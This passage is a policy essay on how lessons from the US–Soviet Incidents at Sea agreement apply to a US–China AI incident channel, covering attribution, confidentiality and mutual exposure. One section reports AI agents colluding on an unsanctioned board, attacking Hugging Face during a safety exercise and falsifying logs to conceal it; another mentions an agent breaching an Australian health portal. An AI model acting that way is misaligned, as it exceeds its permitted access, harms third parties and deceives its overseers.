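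Identifying a drone's owner is a greater difficulty. The Navy's 2008 instruction asks crews to photograph the hull numbers or names of ships, because a complaint has to identify whose ship was involved. Several countries may have bought the same model of drone, and companies run some craft under contract. CNAS gives the example of Saildrone, whose uncrewed vessels worked for the U.S. Navy in the Persian Gulf. In the illustration, q is the chance that the victim both sees a breach and can attribute it, so clear film of an unmarked boat is not enough.

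Markings would help, and Horowitz and Scharre suggest using them to show how autonomous a system is, though they also see why a rival might not believe them. A rival can see the missiles under a fighter's wing when the plane tips it, but autonomy isn't visible, so a state has to choose to signal it and might gain from lying. Even an honest signal can mislead, since operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems. A rule requiring markings that show the owner would be easier to check and more useful for enforcement than one requiring a label for the level of autonomy.

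Uncrewed systems may also make harassment more tempting. CNAS notes that a state might deliberately provoke one to learn from its reaction about its programming or its remote operator's training. Harassing a crewed ship has always produced some intelligence, but nobody dies if an uncrewed boat sinks, so the experiment is less risky. Attribution would become less certain at the same time, and either change alone would make restraint harder to sustain.

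An accord without inspectors might suit China. According to CNAS, China tends to see verification as an advantage for the stronger party, and some Chinese experts think the United States misused it against the Soviet Union. China also tends to want trust before verification, whereas Western governments typically hope that confidence-building measures will create trust. CNAS recommends provisions that states can verify, and most of the items it considers good choices could be checked with cameras and ordinary sensors, without a foreign official on a Chinese ship or base.

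### A pledge on nuclear weapons that nobody can check

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz cites this as evidence that the two countries share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war. The agreement lacks the features that made naval complaints possible. If either government gave software control of its launch systems, no foreign crew would be there to film it, and the other government might not find out until a launch.

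The Soviet Perimeter system shows how long such doubts can last. Most accounts say it was designed to detect signs of a nuclear attack and, if the General Staff did not respond, to pass launch authority to local commanders. Horowitz reports that specialists still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. If specialists can't settle these questions decades later, Washington and Beijing can hardly expect to settle them about each other's current systems.

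The pledge may still hold for reasons unrelated to detection. Horowitz and Scharre argued in 2021 that most states would sign such a commitment only if they already intended to keep humans in charge of launches. A government that wants human control for its own sake may not need to check on its rival first. In the illustration, such a government is not tempted to break the pledge, so T is no greater than R, and restraint holds even if q is zero.

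That argument holds only while both governments continue to prefer human control. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that a state might sign and cheat if it feared that an enemy could destroy its leaders before they ordered a response. An automatic launch system would then seem to protect its ability to respond. A state's view of that danger could change during a crisis, and the other side would have no way of knowing.

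### Tracing the agents that broke into Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how long attribution can take when an AI system causes an incident. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.

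On 26 August, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Outsiders therefore waited more than six weeks for an independent explanation of what the agents had done, even though the company running them had acknowledged the problem.

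Like a captain whose ship has collided with something in fog, Hugging Face knew about the attack before the agents' owner had identified them as the source. Chai counts a ship's records among the proofs of fault at a review, but the evidence here was less reliable because, as VOA reported, the agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Anyone reviewing such a case would want the victim's records as well as the owner's.

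The incident was also an easy case in some respects. OpenAI could examine its own agents' activity, and Hugging Face had already announced an unexplained attack. Both companies are based in the United States, so the case didn't test whether one government would warn another. The breach of an Australian government health data portal did cross a border. Australia announced that an OpenAI agent was responsible, but a victim's announcement is little evidence of how long the agent had access, or whether the Australians found the breach themselves or learned of it from OpenAI.

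If officials had to wait for attribution before using an incident channel, they would often be too late. The naval procedure avoids this by separating the quick message from the full report. An attaché can hear about a close pass within days, and the two sides can argue over the evidence at the review. With AI, governments could similarly send a first notice that a system appears to have escaped control, correct it as engineers learn more, and hold a review afterward like the one Godek and Elmgren propose. Both governments would need to preserve their logs until the review had finished, as American fleet commanders keep their records.

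### Why a government has to hear from its own companies first

A navy gained little from denying an incident that the other side had filmed. An AI company, however, may be the only party that knows its agents have entered foreign servers. If it reports the intrusion, it can expect questions from regulators, customers and perhaps the police. Its government then has to decide whether to admit the failure to a rival government, and doing so might also reveal what the system can do. If the company says nothing, it may face no consequences.

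Under an incident channel, a government would breach the agreement by not reporting an incident it had promised to report. To catch the breach, the other government would have to learn of the incident and show that the first government knew about it. The second step is difficult because, to Beijing, an American government that concealed an incident would look the same as one that had never heard of it, and Washington would have the same problem with Beijing.

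This is another reason for Triolo's condition that each government first require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. Besides producing reports, a legal duty makes ignorance a weaker excuse. If an incident comes to light and the government says it did not know, either the company broke the law or the government isn't telling the truth, and the other side can ask which. Without that duty, the government could simply answer that nobody had told it.

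Existing laws are only a partial solution. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour deadline, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

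California's definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It's debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a safety exercise, would qualify. The reports also go to a state office, while the federal government would run the American side of the channel. The office may forward the reports but doesn't have to.

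Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives signatories two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. An American company could therefore have to report an incident to the EU that no one has yet been required to report to the US government, although the EU has no part in the US–China channel.

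China's deadlines are shorter, but the rules have a different purpose. Under its national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to report a sufficiently serious incident, and most other network operators have four. The authorities would therefore probably learn quickly of an attack on a Chinese hospital, whose operator has a clear duty to report it, whether or not AI was involved. If a Chinese developer's agents escaped and damaged someone else's network, the developer's duty to report would be much less clear, because its own systems might be working normally.

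## Little public and political attention

A government that hears of an incident in time may still not want to admit it while newspapers and political opponents are watching. American and Soviet naval officers mostly avoided this problem by keeping their complaints between the two navies. Winkler recalled in his 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that during the Cold War, the office of the chief of naval operations stamped papers for the annual review "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", which let the Soviets read them but kept out nearly everyone else.

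The agreement itself was public. Three weeks after the 1983 review, Navy Secretary Lehman said at a news conference that the agreement had worked very well. In the remarks that Winkler quotes, Lehman talked about patterns of harassment and changes in procedure but named no captain or pilot. The public could therefore learn that the two navies met and that American officials liked the results, but not who had admitted what.

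### What an audience does to an admission

An admiral who admits that one of his pilots flew too close gives the other side something to use against him. In a closed meeting, the other delegation can do little more than hold him to his promise to correct it. If the admission appears in a newspaper, his superiors and rivals at home can ask why he conceded a point to the enemy. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the harm leaders suffer when their own public sees them back down. A Soviet admiral had no voters, but he answered to the Communist Party and competed with more influential services.

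Publicity doesn't rule out every concession. Lehman mentioned at his news conference that the Americans had changed their procedure after a Soviet complaint. But the two navies had already settled that quarrel, and he could present the change as part of a success.

Privacy also gives delegates less reason to make accusations, because no outside audience hears them. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American side at the first review in May 1973, ordered his delegation to do "no posturing, no bragging" and to accept that the Russians could be right. An airline had mislaid the Soviets' luggage, and when their leader, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, demanded to know where it was, Weinel replied on impulse that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of his stay telling people that Weinel was an honest man. Winkler treats Weinel's lie as the beginning of trust between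 the delegations, but it might have caused a diplomatic dispute if a reporter had overheard it.

Because few people knew about the naval reviews, canceling one would also have been a poor way for a president to show anger at Moscow. Few voters would have noticed, and the Navy would have lost a useful meeting.

### The reviews from 1980 to 1985

The early 1980s gave American politicians several reasons to make such a gesture.

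| Review | Background | Changes to the meeting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980, Moscow | Invasion of Afghanistan; harassment of the USS Harlan County | Five days instead of ten; no goodwill tour | Took place in May as planned |
| 1981, Washington | New Reagan administration; war in Afghanistan | Same short format | Took place; cordial |
| 1982, Moscow | War in Afghanistan | No overnight travel outside Moscow for the Americans | Took place; cordial |
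| 1983, Washington | Before the Soviets shot down the Korean airliner | Modest social programme | Took place; cordial |
| 1984, Moscow | Airliner disaster; Soviet interference with the salvage work | None recorded | Took place; Soviets conciliatory |
| 1985, Washington | Killing of Major Nicholson in East Germany | Americans cut the social events | Delayed until November |

The United States boycotted the Moscow Olympics in the summer of 1980 because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but two months earlier it had sent naval officers to Moscow for the agreement's review. Hardly anyone followed the review compared with the Olympics, which fits the idea that low attention protected it. The comparison is not proof, because the officers also had near-collisions to discuss, a practical reason to meet that the athletes lacked. Cifrino argued for going on legal grounds and because the forum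 was useful, and nothing in Winkler's account suggests that anyone at the Pentagon mentioned publicity. The Navy's complaints about the Harlan County were a reason to go, and low attention probably removed a reason to cancel.

Declassified papers in the Reagan Library's *Navy* file show the next administration making the same decision. In April 1981, L. Paul Bremer of the State Department told Richard Allen, the national security adviser, that the two sides had held the reviews every year "whatever the climate of U.S.-Soviet relations". He proposed keeping the shortened format. Chris Shoemaker of the National Security Council staff agreed. He passed on the view of Dennis Blair, who had attended a session and found it short, businesslike and free of ideology. Blair thought the Soviets valued the talks more than the Americans did, as "a membership badge in the superpower navy club". Allen approved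 Bremer's proposal.

The review did get political attention, as far up as the White House, but in the form of a few short, classified memos between officials who had no public position to defend. One of Shoemaker's reasons for going ahead doesn't fit the explanation very well. He thought it was desirable to keep up "some form of public contact with the Soviets", so he saw the public existence of the talks as an advantage.

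The airliner disaster tested the 1984 review. The 1983 review had taken place in the spring, before a Soviet fighter shot down the airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people aboard. Kurth called the Soviet Navy's interference with the salvage work "a very severe challenge to the agreement", and public anger at Moscow had been intense, but the 1984 review was still private enough for Soviet officers to discuss their conduct openly. The agreement's narrow scope probably helped too, because the officers could discuss what their ships had done during the salvage without having to defend the shooting. Privacy or narrow scope alone would predict the same result.

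The most revealing case is the killing of Major Arthur Nicholson, whom a Soviet sentry shot in March 1985 while he was monitoring a Soviet military installation in East Germany. Washington wanted an apology and compensation for his family. One of its first responses was an unannounced meeting in April between senior officers from the two sides, and a State Department spokesman would confirm only that it had taken place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985). Another, which was public and did not reduce safety, was the decision to send no military delegation to the fortieth anniversary of the meeting of American and Soviet troops at the Elbe. The administration had planned to send a colour guard at most, one of the veterans organising the ceremony told the Los Angeles Times.

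The naval review came next. Winkler writes that Weinberger, the defence secretary, postponed it, but newspapers at the time gave a different account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea*, the Pentagon announced that it would cut the social and informal sessions because the Soviets had not apologised or paid compensation. The Soviets then cancelled without a formal explanation, and the two navies missed a scheduled review for the first time. *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*, an editorial in the same newspaper, said that Weinberger had acted over the Navy's protests and without consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Both accounts can be true if Weinberger's actions caused the delay but the Soviets made the decision.

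The Americans had cut the hospitality before, and the Soviet officers had been offended but had carried on. In 1985 the Pentagon tied the cut to a demand for an apology, and the demand became public. If a Soviet delegation had then come to Washington, it would have seemed to accept punishment on behalf of its government. The Soviets never explained their decision, so this motive is a guess, but it fits the timing. The killing alone does not seem to have made technical talks impossible, because American, Soviet and Japanese negotiators finished a round of talks in Moscow that May on preventing another airliner disaster. Their governments exchanged notes confirming an accord in October.

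The Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, expressed regret for Nicholson's death only in 1988, after American leaders had raised it repeatedly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apologize for Killing U.S. Officer in 1985*. In the mid-1980s, by contrast, a Soviet admiral admitted at a review that a pilot had broken the rules. The privacy of the reviews can explain only part of the difference, because a killing is much harder to admit than a dangerous pass.

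Obscurity also had a disadvantage in 1985. The Navy could not overrule Defence Secretary Weinberger, and because few people knew about the agreement, it had few defenders outside the Navy. The editorial was one of the few sources of pressure on him, though there is no sign that it changed his mind.

### A loud signing and a quiet routine

One objection to this explanation is that the agreement began with much political attention. Herbert Okun, deputy head of the American negotiating team, was sure of a deal as soon as Nixon accepted an invitation to Moscow, because "leaders want to sign agreements at summits". The summit sped up the talks and gave the text the authority of both governments. Winkler thinks that authority made the agreement stronger than later accords with China, which only the defence ministries signed.

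The objection is right about the signing, where an audience is useful because leaders are claiming a success. But a review is mostly about things that have gone wrong, often because of somebody in the room or under his command, and an audience makes it harder to admit fault. It also helped that the treaty limiting missile defences, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed a day later, was much bigger news, so journalists had little reason to follow the naval agreement once the leaders had gone home.

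### Publishing the video

Military incidents have become more public since then. In 2023 Winkler noted that leaders are now more likely to learn of their own forces' alleged misbehaviour from social media. A Chinese fighter had recently flown close to an American B-52 bomber, and the encounter received so much publicity that he doubted a Chinese admiral would ever admit to bad piloting in a similar case. After a Russian fighter and an American Reaper drone collided over the Black Sea that March, the American military published the drone's footage within days.

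Winkler sees such publicity as an effort to exploit misbehaviour in front of a wider audience, much as American and Soviet newspapers did before 1972. Governments also have better reasons for publicising incidents. Russia denied that its fighter had touched the Reaper, and footage is a good way to answer a public denial. It can also show allies, or countries that have not taken a side, who was at fault.

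Another reason is that a private complaint may not help if the officer who receives it does not want the harassment to stop. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the nominee to lead American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he believed Chinese forces had "been directed to be more aggressive". If he was right, a quiet complaint to the Chinese military would reach people carrying out a policy that only pressure on the government could change. China has also suspended military contacts at times, leaving American officers with no meeting at which to present their film of an incident.

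Publicity may result from failing consultations as much as it causes them to fail. In the 1960s, the navies accused each other publicly because they had no better place to do it. Still, each published video makes a private admission less likely the next time, so it would be sensible to complain privately first and publish only if nothing changes. The possibility of publication might even make private complaints more effective.

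Encounters between uncrewed systems will produce more footage, because most such craft carry cameras and many routinely transmit their images. The owner's navy might find it easier to admit fault, since it could blame the software instead of an officer. But a public admission would reveal a flaw in that type of boat to every rival, while a private one would reveal it only to the government that complained. Confidential reviews would therefore be at least as valuable for autonomous craft as they were for crewed ships.

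### Everyone hears about the AI talks

The US–China talks on AI have been public, with both leaders speaking about them openly. Before the September summit, Trump wrote on social media that "Super Intelligence" would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. At the White House, Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The White House then announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI.

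The Chinese accounts did not adopt the term "SI". The state news agency Xinhua used "AI" for the talks just before the summit, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and again after the Shenzhen meeting in November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives Bessent's "SI" and Xinhua's "AI" in accounts of the same meeting. The difference could matter for the incident channel, because researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people in almost every field. An official who read "SI incident" in that sense could exclude most failures of present systems. The two sides can remove the ambiguity by listing the events that require a warning, whatever they call the technology, though the title of the text already has a political meaning in Washington.

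American officials have also set public limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). At the Asia-Pacific summit, Trump repeated his opposition to global rules while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). A shared definition of an AI incident is far from global governance, but officials working on one would know that opponents could describe it that way.

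The Treasury's role in the talks adds to their public exposure. Bessent proposed the channel, explained it in a speech and announced the Shenzhen understanding on television. Unlike the admirals who ran the naval reviews, he also has to defend American trade policy in public. When he announced the understanding, AsiaOne reported, he also discussed chip restrictions and the leaders' trade talks, and said that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He may be right about those models, but a Chinese official who had to report an incident to the Treasury would be supplying evidence for an accusation its head had already publicly made.

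The leaders' meetings get even more coverage. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes hand-holding and a brief hug, with a dispute over chips in the background. It also mentions another meeting expected in Miami in December and a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told the newspaper that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or export controls, and that both sides might want to start where they could more easily show results. A technical procedure for reporting failures is hard to present to the public as that kind of result.

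### Routine exchange beneath the summits

The naval precedent gives some reason for optimism, since the 1972 agreement also began at a summit and then became a routine matter for specialists. The September 2026 announcements could likewise give officials permission to meet. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the summit mattered because it set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Officials also held the September talks on AI before either government had said much about them.

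For now, leaders and cabinet members account for most of the visible activity on AI. Warner and Gorshkov signed an agreement that required a meeting within a year and specified who would receive complaints, so naval officers had work to do whether or not their leaders met again. The November date for the "next exchange" on AI covers only one meeting. If officials meet only when a summit is coming, they will not meet if the summit is cancelled.

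A fixed calendar would reduce that danger. The two governments could agree to hold a meeting of testers and engineers in the same month each year, led by deputies whom reporters seldom follow, and to publish only the date and a general agenda. Cifrino's argument in 1980 depended on such an expectation, because skipping a review would have looked like a breach. Bessent could still announce the results, as Lehman did in 1983, if he left out the individual cases.

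Some incidents would be public anyway, as the Hugging Face break-in and the breach of the Australian health portal were. In its public report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted to something worse than most of what the admirals discussed in private. It had reasons to do so that a navy lacks. Its victim was a well-known company that had already raised the alarm, and customers would hardly have trusted OpenAI if someone else had revealed the truth first. Governments have fewer such reasons to admit a failure to a rival, so confidentiality would still matter more to them than to the companies.

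### Who has a claim to know

Secrecy did the public little harm in the naval case, because the people at risk were mostly the navies' own sailors and aircrew. A dangerous pass over a destroyer seldom harmed anyone else. But outsiders had to take the word of officials such as Lehman that the reviews worked.

AI incidents more often harm people outside the two governments than incidents at sea do. Suppose an American company's AI agents shut down a hospital in China, and Washington warns Beijing in confidence. The hospital needs to know at once what is in its network, and so do other hospitals that use the same software. Patients may have a claim to compensation. If both governments kept the incident secret, the people best able to limit the damage might be the last to hear of it.

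Secrecy could also make it harder to find the source of an attack. A destroyer's crew could identify the ship that had nearly hit them without the public's help. The victim of a network attack often doesn't know who is responsible, and an announcement may prompt other companies to check whether their own systems were involved. Hugging Face's announcement came four days before OpenAI found that its agents were the likely source, though this may be a coincidence.

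The companies benefit from confidentiality, since a report on an escaped system could describe the flaw that let it out. They also have reason to fear how governments use confidentiality. A developer would want to know exactly what its government was passing to Beijing, and might report less if it could not find out.

Reporting laws such as California's are based on the idea that public officials need to know how often advanced models fail. Legislators can't judge whether such a law works if the most serious cases are handled only through a private diplomatic channel. They also couldn't tell whether the channel went unused because nothing happened or because officials chose not to use it.

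These interests conflict less if confidentiality covers the exchange between governments and not the incident. A company would still have to warn its victims and report to regulators as the law requires. The governments would not disclose the technical details that Washington sends to Beijing, or what each side says about fault at a later review. Each government could publish the number of warnings it sent and received in a year, and brief selected legislators on individual cases. The public would then learn more than the navies ever told it, and officials could still admit mistakes privately at the review.

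The hardest case would be an incident that neither the victim nor the press knows about. Telling Beijing before telling the victim would be difficult to defend if it became known, but telling the victim first could put the story in the press before officials had reached their counterparts. The two governments could agree to notify the victim and each other within the same few hours, but they would have to accept that some warnings would become public almost as soon as they sent them.

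## Equal exposure to harm

Privacy made it easier for an admiral to admit a mistake, but he also needed a reason to want the meetings. The usual explanation is that each navy could endanger the other's ships and crews. This was not yet true at the start of the Cold War, but became so over about fifteen years as the Soviet Navy moved from its own coast into the oceans.

### How the Soviet Navy came to share the risk

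In the 1950s the United States did most of the spying. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012), a study for the US National Defense University, describes American aircraft photographing the Soviet Union and recording its electronic signals from along its borders and, for a time, from inside them. The United States could use airfields across Europe and Asia. The Soviet Union had few foreign bases and a coastal navy, so it could not do the same to the United States. Instead, after shooting down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory in 1960, it asked the UN Security Council to call the flight an act of aggression, and lost by seven votes to two with two abstentions, as UNCLOS Debate recounts. A government in that position wants the spying to stop and gains little from rules that make it safer.

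In July 1960 the American submarine George Washington fired a Polaris ballistic missile while submerged. McKinney (2019), reviewing Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, writes that Moscow then gave its navy priority again, because submarines could now launch nuclear weapons from under water. The Soviet navy first sent spy ships disguised as trawlers, which manoeuvred aggressively around American warships, especially carriers, and sometimes collided with them. Long-range Tu-95 aircraft also collected intelligence, and such missions became common off both American coasts. According to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler traced the incidents of the 1960s to the naval buildup that Admiral Gorshkov led after the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis.

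The civilian fleet grew as well. Soviet fishing boats worked near the United States, and more merchant ships sailed to and from Cuba. In 1970 the Soviet Navy held an exercise called Okean 70, in which more than 200 vessels simulated war in several parts of the world at once.

The United States was still carrying out reconnaissance near the Soviet Union in 1970. On the evening of 17 November, Georgi Korniyenko, the Soviet official who also conveyed Moscow's acceptance of the talks that month, called in an American diplomat. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1970), he complained that an American reconnaissance aircraft had approached Soviet airspace near Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, and had not responded to signals from Soviet fighters. By then, Soviet crews were also doing reconnaissance off the American coast.

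### Why restraint became worth more than harassment

A ship that collects intelligence has to stay close to a potential enemy for days or weeks, often far from help. If Soviet destroyers hampered American spy ships, American destroyers could do the same to Soviet spy ships. Redden and Saunders call this the "mutual vulnerability of collection assets" and argue that it gave both governments an interest in rules that made surveillance safer without ending it. The surveillance clause in the 1972 agreement fits this interest closely, because each navy gave up some harassment and could watch the other at less risk.

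Harassment had also become more dangerous because it had moved from the air to the sea. The air incidents of the 1940s and 1950s killed many people, but they usually involved a few aircraft in known places, and controllers on the ground could speak to the pilots throughout. A collision between two destroyers in the middle of a large exercise might draw in every warship nearby before anyone in Moscow or Washington knew about it. This could happen almost anywhere, because the Soviet Navy now had ships in many seas. The Soviet doubts about young captains suggest that senior officers could not be sure the captains involved would handle it well.

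The Soviet Navy had grown quickly but could not stop American warships from tracking Soviet merchant ships around the world, or perhaps intercepting them. Winkler thinks rules of conduct appealed to Moscow partly because they gave these ships some protection. The 1973 protocol on non-military ships added to that protection.

At a conference for the Russian Navy's 300th anniversary, one of the opening speakers said that both sides had seen that an incident between heavily armed ships could lead to a global war. He attributed the 1972 agreement to that "cold-eyed assessment", according to the proceedings published by Naval History and Heritage Command. Moscow rebuffed the American offer in 1968 and accepted it in 1970, the year of the Soviet naval exercise Okean 70. Those dates fit his account, but they fit détente equally well. Redden and Saunders say that there is too little information to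 weigh the causes precisely, though they judge that fear of escalation probably mattered most.

According to their study, the number of incidents also fell in late 1968 and stayed low through 1969, when no agreement existed. American expressions of concern were one of several causes. The harassment returned in 1970. Shared danger could apparently produce restraint for about a year, but the restraint lasted longer once the two navies had put it in writing and had to answer for lapses.

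The evidence about Soviet motives is also thinner than many accounts suggest. McKinney criticises Winkler for using almost no Russian sources, although Winkler interviewed or wrote to nearly every important American participant. Redden and Saunders rely on Winkler for several of the Soviet motives they describe. Much of what English-language readers know about why Moscow wanted an agreement therefore comes from what Americans thought at the time or remembered afterwards.

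### What the two governments wanted from the rules

The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?* summarises a talk by Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, that drew on American negotiating records. He argued that both governments cared more about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other strategic and tactical aims than about solving a common problem. In his view, the agreement changed the form of their confrontation but did not ease the tension.

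The American papers support his account of the motives. In February, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971) passed on Nixon's order for a study of the coming talks, with particular attention to "the military and intelligence factors involved". In November, after the first round, Sonnenfeldt recommended more study so that the American position in any second round would protect "our operational and intelligence interests". The papers he sent forward include a draft report to the president, which noted that the provisional text from Moscow met all the major American objectives, partly because the Soviets had agreed to put off the questions Warner had no instructions to discuss, mostly about encounters between aircraft. Warner expected the Soviets to withhold final approval until they got something in a second round.

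All of this is consistent with the exposure explanation. Two drivers who want to avoid a crash can still argue about who gives way, each preferring a rule that suits his own route. A government that felt no danger would not have bothered to bargain. But the records undermine the idea that shared danger made the two navies generous, or that another pair of rivals will easily agree on terms once they see the danger.

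Zhang's claim about the results needs different evidence, because papers from 1971 can't show what happened after 1972. Some of the later record supports him. The navies went on shadowing each other, and submarines kept competing under water, where the agreement had no rules. The confrontation also moved to waters the agreement did not cover. McKinney writes that Washington began a more aggressive programme of asserting navigation rights in 1979, and during one of these voyages, in 1988, Soviet frigates rammed two American ships off Crimea.

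The summary's phrase "merely changed the form" goes too far, because a confrontation with fewer collisions is better for the people aboard. Relations in general were dreadful in 1983, but Lehman said that the naval side was "getting better rather than worse", according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two navies even discussed the ramming at the annual review in the summer after it happened, where a Soviet admiral called the American voyages "unnecessarily provocative". McKinney recounts that Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, the American representative, agreed with him and recommended that the United States back off. In McKinney's reading of the 1989 settlement over innocent passage, Washington accepted in return that it no longer needed to demonstrate the right so provocatively.

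### Equal, or only large enough

The two sides' exposure was never strictly equal. The Soviets had more reason to fear for their merchant ships and more doubts about their captains. The Americans asked for the talks, so they apparently felt the danger earlier or worried about it more.

The repeated game used earlier to explain enforcement helps show whether the difference matters, because each navy weighs the gain from a breach against its own later losses. A navy's exposure is how much worse off it is when both sides harass each other than in an ordinary encounter (R−P in the formula). The table varies only the exposure and keeps the earlier invented values of 2 for the gain from a breach and 0.8 for the weight on the next encounter.

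| Exposure (loss in each later encounter) | Total later loss, discounted | Share of breaches the victim must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | One in eight |
| 2 | 8 | One in four |
| 1 | 4 | One in two |
| 0.5 | 2 | All of them |
| 0.25 | 1 | No share is high enough |

For restraint to last, each navy's exposure to harm has to be large enough, but the two don't have to be equal. Suppose the victim detects half of all breaches. Navies with exposures of 4 and 1 will both follow the rules, although one has four times as much to lose. If the second navy's exposure falls to 0.25, it will break the rules no matter how exposed the first navy is. Whether restraint lasts therefore depends on the navy with less at stake.

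Inequality matters more in the negotiation. The side that needs an agreement less can wait or ask for something in return, as Moscow did before and during the talks. Chai's point that each warship is valuable explains why almost any navy meets the minimum, but not why one might still hold out for better terms.

Requiring only a minimum level of exposure also makes the explanation easier to test. Almost no pair of countries would meet a requirement of equal exposure, but one can ask how much the side with less to lose would suffer if restraint ended. Redden and Saunders ask much the same question about China, whose navy did not yet run surveillance on the American scale when they wrote.

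### When no crew is aboard

Removing the crew lowers the cost of losing a ship or aircraft, and people draw opposite conclusions from this.

Shugart's 2024 study for CNAS is more hopeful, suggesting that uncrewed systems can serve as a stabilising "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, the sequence of steps by which a dispute grows from protests to war. Without them, the next step after a warning may be to damage a ship with two hundred sailors on board. Sinking an uncrewed boat instead lets a government show that it is serious without killing anyone, which helps leaders who want to look firm without starting a war. After a Russian fighter brought down an American drone in 2023, Washington published footage of the encounter, a mild response compared with what the death of a crew might have led to.

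The Soviet spy trawlers are an imperfect precedent for uncrewed systems. They collided with American warships, but McKinney points out that the potential for escalation was limited because the trawlers were unarmed. That potential grew in the later 1960s, when armed Soviet warships began doing the same thing. The trawlers carried crews, so they show only that incidents stay smaller when one of the vessels can't shoot, and many uncrewed systems can shoot.

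The opposing worry is that governments will take a step more often when they have less to lose from it. In the illustration, removing the crew lowers a navy's exposure because a period of mutual harassment does it less harm. If exposure falls from 2 to 1, the victim has to catch half of all breaches instead of a quarter. Uncrewed craft also give a rival more to gain from a breach, since it can provoke one to see how it responds. Total risk could therefore rise even if each incident is less dangerous. If harassment became three times as common and each case half as likely to escalate, the total risk would rise by half.

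Another difficulty is that nobody knows in advance how a government will react to losing a drone, since, as CNAS notes, its intentions may change. A commander who assumes that nobody fights over a machine may be wrong if the machine is large and expensive, carries secret sensors, or is the fifth lost that month. When a crew is aboard, both sides at least know that killing them would be serious.

Exposure is also unequal when a crewed ship meets an uncrewed one, because a collision can kill the ship's sailors but not the uncrewed boat's operator. CNAS expects such meetings to be at least as likely as those between two uncrewed craft, and notes that the stakes may be higher. If both navies have similar fleets of frigates and drone boats, the inequality evens out over time. But a navy that relied mostly on cheap uncrewed craft could harass a navy of crewed ships while risking much less, so it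 would gain less from rules that protect crews.

Shugart acknowledges that the half-rung conflicts with the rules, and warns that in a full-blown crisis one or both sides may set aside the confidence-building measures the study recommends, because a low-stakes way to act is useful then. The recommendations would let either side exempt its uncrewed systems at any time, except from a ban on carrying nuclear weapons. This right makes the text easier to sign and probably does little harm in quiet years, when most encounters take place. But the study also describes a region where whoever fires missiles first gains a large advantage, so a small incident in a crisis may leave leaders little time to choose the half-rung.

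Neither view rests on measurements, and the answer may depend on the type of machine. A navy can easily overlook the loss of a small uncrewed boat, and one that sends out hundreds may accept some harassment as routine. For a large aircraft or an armed ship, the older reasoning largely holds even without a crew. Washington and Beijing may also want to avoid an accident for reasons unrelated to their drones. CNAS suggests that the United States wants to preserve the existing order in the region, while Chinese doctrine stresses keeping "effective control" of a crisis. Each interest may be strong enough to make that country want to avoid an accident.

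### How exposed Washington and Beijing feel to AI

The evidence that AI incidents expose both countries to harm is mostly what their governments have said and prepared for. China has its 2025 emergency plan, and Elmgren and Koh report that Xi has repeatedly called for systems to monitor technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, and that he recently named "technological loss of control" as a particular concern. They also write that the limited release of Mythos seems to have changed the US administration's approach, which led to an executive order strengthening government oversight of the most advanced models.

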